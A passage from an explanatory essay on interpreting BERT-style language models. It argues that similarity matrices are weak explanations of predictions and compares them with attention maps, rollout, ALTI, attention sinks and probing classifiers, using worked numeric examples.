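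A matrix from completed sentences has an even weaker link to the prediction, because it compares two hidden states. Li and colleagues point out that BERT's training objective never involves the dot product of two hidden states, so it is hard to derive what this product means. They describe only an indirect connection. When two contexts often occur with the same word, training pulls both of their states towards that word's vector, and so towards each other. Attention does compare pairs of tokens by dot product, but only after multiplying their states by the query and key matrices, which can turn two dissimilar states into a close match.

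After the last layer and the head's transformation, the dot product of the hidden state of *insects* with the output vector of *wings* would indicate how well *wings* fits in the place of *insects*, as in "All wings have [MASK]". This is because BERT learns to predict the word at each position chosen in training, including some where the original word is still visible. The matrix should instead show whether *insects* makes *wings* more likely elsewhere in the sentence.

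### The assumptions behind a dark cell

To treat similarity as a reason for the prediction, a reader of the matrix has to assume that:

1. The vector for the predicted word was part of the calculation that produced the prediction.
2. If this vector is similar to that of a context word, information from the context word reached the prediction.
3. If the two vectors are not similar, the context word had little effect.
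4. The context word favoured this prediction over its rivals.

The table of dot products for CBOW meets these conditions almost completely. A matrix of cosines from BERT can fail all of them.

If the vector for *wings* comes from a completed sentence, the model computed it in a later run, after making the prediction. The same procedure would produce a row of cosines for any word in the blank. "All insects have wheels" would get a full row even if the model had given *wheels* a very low probability. Similar vectors in the later run therefore cannot explain why a word had a high probability in the earlier one.

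Both runs use the same parameters, so it is reasonable to guess that an association between *wings* and *insects* in the second run was probably also at work in the first. However, the blank starts from the vector for [MASK] in the first run and from the embedding of *wings* in the second. The queries, keys and attention weights can therefore differ from the first layer on, and the second run may use *insects* differently or hardly at all.

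### Similarity without influence

Two words can have similar vectors even if neither affects the other. Their input embeddings may already be similar before the model processes the sentence. Their hidden states can also become similar because both incorporate information from a third word. In "All insects have wings", for example, the cosine similarity between *insects* and *wings* could rise because both incorporate information from *have*.

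Training also makes the hidden states of words in the same sentence more similar. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) retrained a small version of BERT to study this process in *Contextual Representation Learning beyond Masked Language Modeling*. They measured the average cosine between hidden states from the same context and subtracted the average for different contexts. This difference began to grow only between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, when the embeddings of words that often occur together, such as *bank* and *money*, had moved closer to each other.

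Fu and colleagues then trained two models with fixed embeddings. With random embeddings, hidden states from the same context were hardly more alike than those from different contexts. With embeddings from a fully trained model, a difference appeared after about 4,000 steps. Their explanation is that training pulls the state at each masked position towards the embedding of the missing word. If several missing words in a sentence have similar embeddings, training pulls their states in similar directions. A high cosine between *wings* and *insects* may therefore be a by-product of training on texts about insects, regardless of what information passed between the two words in this sentence.

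Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so cos(a, b) equals cos(b, a). In a completed sentence, information can pass between *insects* and *wings* in both directions. Either direction could make the cell darker, and the colour doesn't show which one did, but only an influence of *insects* on the blank could be a reason for the prediction.

### Influence without similarity

A pale cell is just as ambiguous. Kalouli and colleagues took the white cells under *all* as a sign that the model neglects the word, but even in CBOW, a context word can affect a prediction without being similar to the predicted word.

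Add *water* to the earlier example, with the input vector (0, 1). It is at right angles to the output vector of *fly*, so their cosine is 0. The logits for the context *water bird can* are

logit(fly) = (2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.73

logit(swim) = (0.4 + 0.2 + 2) / 3 = 0.87

*Swim* is now ahead, and the probability of *fly* has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47. *Water* raised the logit of *swim* but contributed nothing to the logit of *fly*. The row for *fly* would therefore have a white cell under *water*, even though *water* lowered its probability.

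In a transformer, a word can also change the logit of a candidate that it does not resemble. Suppose that *not* has the vector (0, 1) and that the value matrix turns it into (−1, 0). With an attention weight of 0.5, *not* would contribute 0.5 × 2 × (−1) = −1.0 to the logit of *fly*, although the cosine between their original vectors would be 0. *Not* could also affect the logit indirectly, through other words, as it mostly did in the test on Gemma 3.

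Grammar offers examples of words that can affect a prediction without being similar to the predicted word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses sentence pairs such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse" and the ungrammatical "Phillip was lifting this mice". *This* requires a singular noun but has little in common with the meaning of *mouse*. In a model that follows the rule, *this* must lower the score of *mice* relative to *mouse*, but the vectors of *this* and *mouse* don't need to be similar. Quantifiers and negations also often restrict the possible answers without naming the topic, so an explanation based on similarity is likely to undervalue them.

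### Why one word and not another

A reason for predicting *wings* should also be a reason for predicting it rather than another word. Yin and Neubig show how much that reason depends on the alternative. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continued with *barking*. Standard methods usually give the most credit to the last word, *from*, which explains why the next word ends in *-ing* but not why the model predicted *barking* rather than another verb. The main reason for predicting *barking* rather than *crying* was *dog*, while the main reason for predicting it rather than *walking* was *stop*, since people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

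In the CBOW example, subtracting one row of the table from the other gives this contrast. *Bird* favours *fly* over *swim* by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and *can* favours neither. Subtracting rows of cosines is less informative because the cosines leave out vector lengths and attention weights, and in completed sentences the vector of *insects* also changes from row to row. A difference of 0.2 between two cells therefore does not correspond to any particular difference in logits.

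Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations, which explain why a model preferred one word to another, on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using 12 types of sentence pair that differ in grammar. These explanations identified the relevant context word more reliably than explanations of a single word, some of which did no better than random scores. The improvement tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction. In a separate experiment, contrastive explanations helped people predict which of two words GPT-2 would choose. Each row of a similarity matrix describes only its own candidate, although listing several candidates makes the matrix look like a comparison.

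### Related words do sway predictions

The best reply to these objections is that related words in the context often do change what a model predicts. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) demonstrated this for BERT in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*. Semantic priming is a well-established effect in psychology: people react faster to a word such as *pilot* after a related word such as *airplane* than after an unrelated one. Misra and colleagues put either *airplane* or *table* before the sentence "I want to become a [MASK]" and measured what they call facilitation:

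F = log₂ p(pilot | airplane, sentence) − log₂ p(pilot | table, sentence)

A value of 1 means that *pilot* is twice as probable after *airplane* as after *table*. Misra and colleagues took 2,112 sets of three words from human priming experiments. They tested each set in ten natural sentences, ranging from very open to highly predictable, and in the neutral sentence "the last word of this sentence is [MASK]". Related words clearly raised the probability of the target in open sentences. The effect was largest in the neutral sentence, where it was especially strong for synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category, such as *bed* and *sofa*.

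The effect shrank as the rest of the sentence became more informative, and in predictable sentences it often reversed. The large version of BERT filled the blank in "she cooked up some eggs, [MASK], and toast" with *bacon* at a probability of 0.78 when the unrelated word *meteorite* came first. After *pork*, *bacon* dropped out of the top five. In a sentence about how a young artist spent the day, *painting* had a probability of 0.79 after *champagne* but 0.10 after *drawing*, a facilitation of

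log₂ (0.10 / 0.79) = −3.0

Misra and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted a case as priming only if the related word raised the probability above its level with no added word. By this standard, single related words primed BERT base in fewer than half of the cases in the more predictable sentences. *Pork* and *bacon* are closely related, so a matrix would probably have a dark cell for them. A reader would take *pork* as a reason for the prediction of *bacon*, although it made *bacon* less likely.

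Related words also influence larger models that process text from left to right, even when those words should not matter. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When they gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". They ran 109 such prompts on 13 models and checked whether each answer was closer in meaning to the added word, here *yellow*, than the answer to a control prompt without it. This would happen 50% of the time by chance, but the rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

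The models' predictions might have reflected what kind of person likes yellow. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by making the two sentences about different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, four of them more than when both sentences were about the same person. They also compared sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", measuring how far each shifted the log-odds of *she* against *he* as the next word toward the stereotype. In four models, the average shift was 0.81 when the person used the place or thing and 0.66, which almost doubles the odds, when it was only nearby.

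Relatedness can affect a model's prediction more than whether the event is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compares the probabilities that language models assign to words that make an event possible or impossible. When only the word that made the event impossible was related to the event, the models gave that word the higher probability more than half the time in both languages tested.

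This evidence makes it more reasonable to guess that a dark cell marks a word that influenced the prediction. If *insects* is related to *wings*, it is a good candidate. But the priming and leakage experiments established influence by changing the context and comparing the outputs, and a matrix has no second output to compare. The experiments also found average tendencies over many prompts, and the *pork* example shows that a particular sentence can go against the tendency.

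### Similarity and surprisal

Similarity to the context also correlates with a model's probabilities. Researchers usually express these as surprisal, −log p, which is low when the probability is high. In *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021) compared the surprisal of a sentence's target word with the cosine between its vector and the average vector of the words before it. Words more similar to the context tended to have lower surprisal, with a correlation of −0.480 for GPT-2 and −0.200 for an older recurrent network, which reads word by word and has only one running state as its memory.

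Based on the squared correlations, similarity accounts for about 23% of the variance in GPT-2's surprisal and 4% in the recurrent network's. The 1,160 test sentences came from an experiment on brain responses that used four endings for each beginning. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" was followed by *wrong*, *incorrect*, *lonely* or *screened*. A quarter of the endings were deliberately implausible, and such words are likely to be both improbable and dissimilar to the context. This may have made the correlation stronger than in ordinary text.

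The measure also differs from a similarity matrix. It uses each word's fixed vector instead of a hidden state, and it compares the target with the average of the context instead of with each context word separately. A correlation of −0.48 could arise even if only one word in each sentence mattered, and it would not show which one.

The most extensive study of this relationship is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen. They review the result for *airplane* and *pilot*, the correlation for GPT-2, and correlations of −0.46 and −0.61 for GPT-3 using two other sets of word vectors. They conclude that there is strong evidence of a correlation but "no direct evidence that contextual semantic similarity plays an explicit causal role" in predictions.

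One reason for caution is that words similar to their context may also be common, or may often follow the preceding words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen therefore tried to predict the log probabilities that language models assigned to more than 110,000 words from three properties: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar it is to its context. They tested 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two other designs, and all process text from left to right.

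The three properties together explained up to 98% of the variance. This peak came early in training, when the models' predictions mostly followed word frequency, so similarity contributed little to it. The share later fell but stayed above 50% even in the largest models. Throughout most of training, similarity had an effect even after controlling for the other two properties.

The control for frequency was important because similarities from one set of word vectors had a correlation of up to 0.69 with word frequency, compared with about 0.35 for another set. Once the calculation included frequency and word sequences, the two sets gave much more consistent results. An uncontrolled correlation between similarity and probability may therefore arise partly because common words are both more probable and, in some sets of vectors, closer to other words. Like the 2021 study, this one used fixed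 word vectors, and its authors note that context-dependent vectors might capture similarity better.

The priming and leakage experiments change the context and measure the effect, so they are causal evidence about words, but not about similarity. *Airplane* and *table* differ in how close their vectors are to that of *pilot*, but also in how often they occur near *pilot* in text, and the second difference helps produce the first. Separating the two would require changing the similarity of the vectors without changing anything else the model has learned about the words. In CBOW the similarity is the score, so there is nothing to separate. In BERT, changing the vector of *airplane* would also change its queries, keys and values in the first layer, and through them every later step.

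## Comparison with attention analysis

The model uses attention weights to make its prediction, which gives attention maps an advantage over similarity matrices as explanations. But the size of an attention weight is often a poor guide to how much a word contributes. In BERT, many of the largest weights go to separators and punctuation, which add little to the states that attend to them.

### What an attention map contains

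An attention map is a table of the weights from one attention head. Each row represents a token that the head is updating, and each column represents a token that supplies information. The insect sentence has six tokens, including the two special ones, so each map has 36 cells. BERT base has 144 heads, so the sentence has 5,184 attention weights, compared with thirty cosines in its similarity matrix.

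A token "attends to" another when it gives that token a large weight. The weights can differ by direction, so [MASK] can give *insects* a weight of 0.5 while *insects* gives [MASK] only 0.02. A cosine is the same in both directions. Each attention weight also depends on the other scores in its row, because softmax makes the weights in a row add up to 1. In the earlier example, raising the score of *have* from 1 to 2 would lower the weight of *insects* from 0.52 to 0.39, even though the score of *insects* stayed the same. By contrast, each cosine in a similarity matrix depends only on the two vectors being compared.

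The similarity matrix has a separate row for each prediction, but an attention map does not. All candidates are predicted from the same [MASK] state, so candidates such as *wings* and *nothing* have identical attention maps. Maps computed from the completed sentences would differ, but their weights were not used to make the prediction.

### Grammar and separators

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads on grammar. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's answer, then compared these answers with newspaper sentences labelled for grammar. The best head for direct objects picked the object's verb 86.8% of the time, while always choosing the word two places to the left would be right 40.0% of the time. For determiners such as *the*, the best head was right 94.3% of the time,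 against 51.7% for always choosing the next word. Other relations were harder. For subjects, the best head was right 58.5% of the time, against 45.5% for always choosing the next word, and no single head did well on grammar overall.

In the insect sentence, the determiner head would probably give a large weight from *all* to *insects*. It would probably do the same from *no* to *insect*, whatever the model then predicted. Such a weight is evidence that the head links the two words grammatically, but it doesn't show whether the link affected the choice of *legs* or *wings*.

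Clark and colleagues also found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator. Their texts had up to 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention. The separators gave more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other, so other tokens probably weren't attending to them for information about the whole text. In the head for direct objects, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply.

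*What Does BERT Look At? An Analysis of BERT's Attention* used gradients to measure how much the training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to the separator token were very small. A token's column can therefore be the darkest in an attention map even though attention to that token hardly affects the prediction.

### The 2019 debate

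*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known criticism of attention as explanation. It mainly covers BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then combines the hidden states into one vector for the output. The tasks included classifying texts and answering questions.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left out each word. They compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for leaving words out. For posts about hockey or baseball, the average was at most 0.14 for either comparison.

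Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would lead to the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted *waste*. They found alternative weights that highlighted *was* instead, but the model's output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes in hospital records, apparently from a few telling words. Changing the attention weights did change that model's output.

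The recurrent encoder seems to be part of the problem. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, agreement with gradients was 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification tasks, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suggest that a BiLSTM's hidden state for *waste* may contain information from every other word, while the map attributes all of that state's weight to *waste*. Similarity matrices have the same problem, since the column for *insects* also represents a state that mixes several words.

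Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard, asking only whether the attention weights identified the most important hidden states, regardless of which words those states came from. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, using recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders (which combine only neighbouring words) or no encoder. To test the weights, they set selected ones to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed.

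In one group of recurrent models, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same both when the largest attention weight was removed and when a random one was. This is partly expected because several sentences in a text can reveal its topic. A fairer test removed weights from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

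Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied with further tests on BiLSTMs. They first checked whether the models needed attention. On one news task, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a task doesn't require attention, finding other weights that work equally well is weak evidence about whether attention can explain predictions.

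Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that computes them. They instead trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on all four datasets they kept, though the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They also gave the weights to a simple model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, which shows that the original weights contained useful information about which words mattered.

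Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote "Attention is not not Explanation" in response to Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation". They concluded that attention can offer one plausible explanation among several, but that researchers should be cautious about treating it as the one faithful explanation. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that quite different attention weights could support the same prediction.

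None of the three studies tested a transformer, so their numbers do not apply directly to BERT. Serrano and Smith also warn that whether the decision changes is too crude a measure for language models, where almost anything might change the top word. But mixed hidden states are at least as serious a concern in BERT, which mixes them in every layer. A single head is also only one of BERT's 144.

### Weights on short and long vectors

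A head adds up weighted vectors, so a word's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after multiplication by the head's output matrix. They measure the contribution of token j by the length of the whole term, |αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)|.

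Suppose that [MASK] gives the separator a weight of 0.8 and *insects* a weight of 0.2. If f is (0, 1) for the separator and (10, 0) for *insects*, the output is

0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (10, 0) = (2.0, 0.8)

*Insects* contributes a vector of length 2.0 and the separator one of length 0.8, although the separator has four times the attention weight. The difference in the vectors' lengths before weighting is large but realistic, since lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the BERT head where they varied most. In a typical head, they varied by about 22% around the average.

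Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis of separators on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separators again received large weights but contributed little. Across heads and texts, the separator's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. This fits the no-op theory, because a head can put most of its weight on a token that adds almost nothing.

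The vectors of common words were also shorter than those of rare ones, while their attention weights were hardly related to frequency. An attention map can therefore exaggerate the contributions of function words such as *all* and *not*. This is another reason to doubt the attention check by Kalouli and colleagues, who looked only at weights. But a short vector doesn't mean *not* is unimportant, because a small change in the right direction can still affect the prediction.

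Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their method by using a German–English translation model to match words with their translations. The lengths of the attention-weighted vectors gave more accurate matches than the attention weights alone.

### Following words through the layers

The weights in a late layer refer to states that already mix several words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these states back to the input. They average the heads in each layer and assume that attention and the residual connection, which carries each token's own state forward, contribute equally:

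Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

A is the table of average weights, and I is the identity matrix, which has 1 for each token's link to itself and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the tables for all layers sums over every path from an input token to a final state.

For example, suppose that in the first of two layers, *have* gives *insects* a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, [MASK] gives *have* 0.8 and itself 0.2. [MASK] never attends to *insects*, but some information from *insects* reaches it through *have*. Rollout halves both weights along this path to account for residual connections, so it gives *insects* a share of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A map of either layer's [MASK] row would not show this path.

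Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They compared each method's ranking of the words with how much blanking out each word affected the prediction. The attention weights alone had a correlation of 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as pipe capacities, reached 0.70.

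The results were weaker for a small pretrained version of BERT that classified film reviews. In its last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also masked the pronoun in "Mary convinced John of her love" and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to *his* or *her*. Only attention flow pointed to the person who matched the more probable pronoun.

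The equal split between attention and the residual connection turned out to be wrong for BERT. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a token's new state comes from other tokens:

r = |part from other tokens| / (|part from other tokens| + |part from the token itself|)

| What the calculation includes | Average r in BERT base |
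|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Weights and rollout's equal split | 48.6% |
| Weights, lengths and the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Weights, lengths, the residual connection and normalization | 18.8% |

Attention maps therefore greatly exaggerate how much a token changes in a single layer, though the small changes do add up. If a token kept 81% of its state in each layer, only 0.81¹² = 8% would stay in place through all twelve. With rollout's equal split, only 0.5¹² = 0.02% would. This comparison is rough because r measures lengths rather than shares, and it leaves out the feed-forward networks.

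[MASK] took in more context than other tokens in the middle and later layers, with r between 19% and 30%. This is expected, since [MASK] starts with no information about the missing word. In BERT base, common words tended to take in more context than rare ones, so the column for *all* in a similarity matrix may reflect the surrounding words more than the column for *insects* does.

### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, changed how the contributions within each layer are measured. Their method, ALTI, starts from the same decomposition as the 2021 study. Apart from a constant, the state yᵢ that leaves the attention block is a sum of transformed vectors Tᵢ(xⱼ), one for each token j. These vectors include the effects of the attention weights, the residual connection and normalization. ALTI gives a token more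 credit the closer its transformed vector is to the sum:

dᵢⱼ = |yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)|₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, |yᵢ|₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, |yᵢ|₁ − dᵢₖ)

The subscript 1 stands for the Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Rogue dimensions influence it less than they influence the Euclidean length, which squares the coordinates. ALTI then multiplies the contribution tables of all layers together, as rollout does.

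Suppose that three tokens contribute to [MASK] in a sentence about what a bird does not do:

| Token | Transformed vector | Share by length | Share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | (3, 1) | 48% | 50% |
| *bird* | (1, 1) | 22% | 50% |
| *not* | (−2, 0) | 30% | 0% |

The vectors add up to (2, 2), whose Manhattan length is 4. The vector for *bird* is 2 away from the sum and the vector for *not* is 6 away, so ALTI gives *not* a score of zero, even though removing it would change the sum to (4, 2). ALTI can therefore overlook a word that works against the overall result, as a negation may do.

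On average, ALTI still did better than the older methods. Ferrando and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether a masked verb was singular or plural, then removed the words that each method ranked highest. The probability of the model's answer fell by an average of 0.37 with ALTI's ranking, 0.28 to 0.32 with those of several gradient methods, and 0.11 with rollout's.

Both ALTI and a similarity matrix measure how close vectors are, but ALTI compares a sum with the parts that produced it. If the transformed vector of *insects* changes, the state of [MASK] changes with it. In a similarity matrix from completed sentences, the state of *insects* is not part of the state of *wings*. ALTI's weakness is that it stops before the prediction head. It gives no separate explanation for each possible output, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, so the input words would get the same scores for *wings*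 as for *nothing*.

### Attention sinks

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for tokens such as BERT's separator. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines a sink as a token whose total incoming attention in a head exceeds the average for the other tokens by a chosen threshold. In the diffusion models it examines, which fill in masks over several passes, the sink can move from one pass to the next, so the dark column in a sentence's attention map could move too.

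Attention sinks have little to do with meaning. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes training a language model on texts with a fixed token inserted. The first token remained the sink when the inserted token was more than about 16 places from the start. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the separator and classification tokens in BERT and RoBERTa attract attention whether or not they are relevant.

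A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful to the head. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks also keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. On both accounts, a large weight on a sink limits the flow of information.

Some recent work disputes that sinks do nothing. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a small transformer in which all tokens after a separator attend to it and receive the same added "tag", which the next layer uses to select them. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that sinks in models for images and text carry global information that affects the output. For BERT, the small gradients and short vectors still favour the no-op theory, but sinks may have different functions in different models.

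The wider debate has moved towards using attention maps as a source of hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that these maps show correlations, which researchers need to check by ablation (removing parts of the model). Karimi and Rezaeian (2026) likewise warn in *Explainability in transformer-based models* that attention weights alone may not faithfully represent a model's reasoning.

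### When the two displays agree

An attention map and a similarity matrix come from the same hidden states, and attention itself can make vectors similar, so if both highlight *insects*, the agreement is not independent confirmation. Suppose that *all* and *insects* each give a full stop a weight of 0.9 and themselves 0.1. Let their value vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and let the full stop's be (0.1, 0.1). The head's outputs are (0.19, 0.09) for *all* and (0.09, 0.19) for *insects*, with a cosine of 0.77, even though neither word attends to the other. The residual connection then adds back their earlier states, which can weaken the effect.

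Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) directly compared attention maps and similarity matrices in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*. For each head in BERT, they calculated the dot products between its output vectors for all pairs of tokens. In the last layers, attention fell mainly on full stops and commas, and the most similar vectors tended to belong to words in the same sentence. The two patterns are consistent with each other, but they reflect how the text divides into sentences rather than why BERT would predict a particular word.

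*BOS Summary* cites research that traces attention sinks to very large values in a few dimensions. Such dimensions can also dominate cosine similarities, so a token with unusual values in them could stand out in both displays for that reason alone.

Removing sinks from the comparison helps only partly. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends leaving out punctuation and language tags, which act as sinks in the translation model it studies, before using attention weights for further analysis. But if a head gives the separator 0.97, *insects* 0.02 and *all* 0.01, dropping the separator and rescaling the rest would give *insects* a weight of 0.67, so a head that was doing almost nothing would appear to focus on that word. Using contributions instead of weights, without rescaling, would avoid this.

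Even a perfect attention map could not match every row of a similarity matrix. In the earlier small matrix, *wings* is closest to *insects* and *nothing* is closest to *all*. Both predictions come from the same [MASK] state, which has only one set of attention weights in each head. If a head gives *insects* the largest weight, its weights match the row for *wings* but not the row for *nothing*, although the head contributed to both predictions in the same run.

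## Comparison with probing classifiers

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to read one property from a language model's hidden states. Kletz and colleagues used probes to find traces of *not* in the vectors of other words. A probe can detect information that a similarity matrix hides, because it learns which coordinates matter for the property. But a model may hold information that it never uses, so a successful probe does not explain a prediction either.

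### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether the [MASK] state encodes singular or plural. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the missing word must be *do* rather than *does*, because *pictures* is plural. The experiment has five steps:

1. Run BERT on many sentences of this kind and save the [MASK] state from one layer.
2. Label each state singular or plural, according to the word that the blank must agree with.
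3. Train a classifier on some of the states, leaving BERT itself unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on states from new sentences.
5. Compare the result with a baseline that lacks the information in question.

For the third step, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used a linear probe:

p(singular | r) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here r is the hidden state, θ contains 768 learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If states had only two coordinates and training produced θ = (0, 3) and b = 0, the state (10, 1) would get a probability of σ(3) ≈ 0.95 for singular, and (10, −1) would get σ(−3) ≈ 0.05.

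The simplest baseline always picks the more common label. For [MASK], the vector before the first layer is a good alternative because it contains nothing about the subject. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) used this baseline for a probe on about 2,100 sentences in which a verb, pronoun or determiner had to agree with another word. The probe's score, called compression, is 1 for guessing and higher for better predictions. In a BERT model fine-tuned on such sentences, the score rose from layer to layer, including from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9.

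### Fixed and learned weights

Probes and similarity matrices answer different questions:

| | Similarity matrix | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which words in this sentence have similar vectors? | Can a named property be read from the vectors? |
| Material | One sentence | Many labelled sentences |
| Training | None | One classifier for each property and layer |
| Influence of a coordinate | Depends on the size of its values | Learned from the labels |
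| Result | A number for each pair of words | A score for the whole test set |

The calculations are closely related. The cosine between the [MASK] state r and the state c of a context word is

cos(r, c) = Σᵢ (cᵢ / (|r| |c|)) rᵢ

Like a linear probe, cosine similarity takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of r. But its weights come from the context word's vector, so a coordinate with large values counts heavily even if it is unrelated to the property being probed.

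In the example, the probe confidently gives the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) opposite labels, although their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/101 = 0.98. The first coordinate is the same in both states and supplies nearly all of the similarity, much as a rogue dimension can in BERT's layer 11.

Probes detect only properties that someone thought to label, while a matrix can draw attention to a connection nobody was looking for, such as the one between *nothing* and *all*. A probe's score doesn't show which context word supplied the property. In the agreement sentences, the source is clear only because the researchers chose sentences in which one known word determines the answer.

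### The structural probe

The probe most like a similarity matrix compares pairs of words. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) uses it to look for parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". *Store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four links away in the tree, while *chef* is one link away. The distances in the tree between all pairs of words are enough to reconstruct it, except for the direction of the links.

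The structural probe learns a matrix B such that the squared length of the transformed difference between two hidden states matches their distance in the tree:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Training uses sentences with known trees and minimizes the average gap between the two distances. With A = BᵀB, the formula expands to

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = hᵢᵀAhᵢ + hⱼᵀAhⱼ − 2hᵢᵀAhⱼ

If A were the identity matrix, the last term would contain the ordinary dot product, which is also the numerator of the cosine. The structural probe learns A instead of using a fixed comparison.

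For example, let the states be (5, 0, 0) for *chef*, (1, 1, 0) for *was* and (5, 0, 1.73) for *store*, and let B drop the first coordinate:

| Pair | Cosine | Squared distance after B | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *chef*, *was* | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| *chef*, *store* | 0.94 | 3 | 3 |
| *was*, *store* | 0.67 | 4 | 4 |

By cosine, *chef* is closest to *store*. After the transformation it is closest to *was*, and all three distances match the tree.

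On newspaper sentences, the probe placed 79.8% of the links correctly using layer 7 of BERT base and 82.5% using layer 15 of BERT large. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. When Hewitt and Manning passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, the probe placed only 59.8% of the links correctly, so it can't build good trees from just any representation of a sentence.

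The grammatical information takes up a small part of the space, which *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the "syntactic subspace". Increasing B's output beyond 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gains, although BERT's states have 768 or 1,024. A cosine between complete states combines the grammatical information with everything else the states encode.

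Researchers now apply the same method to newer language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) describes a structural probe with 64 output coordinates that standardizes the hidden states before applying B. Training alone could make B shrink an extreme coordinate, but standardizing probably makes this easier.

### Control tasks

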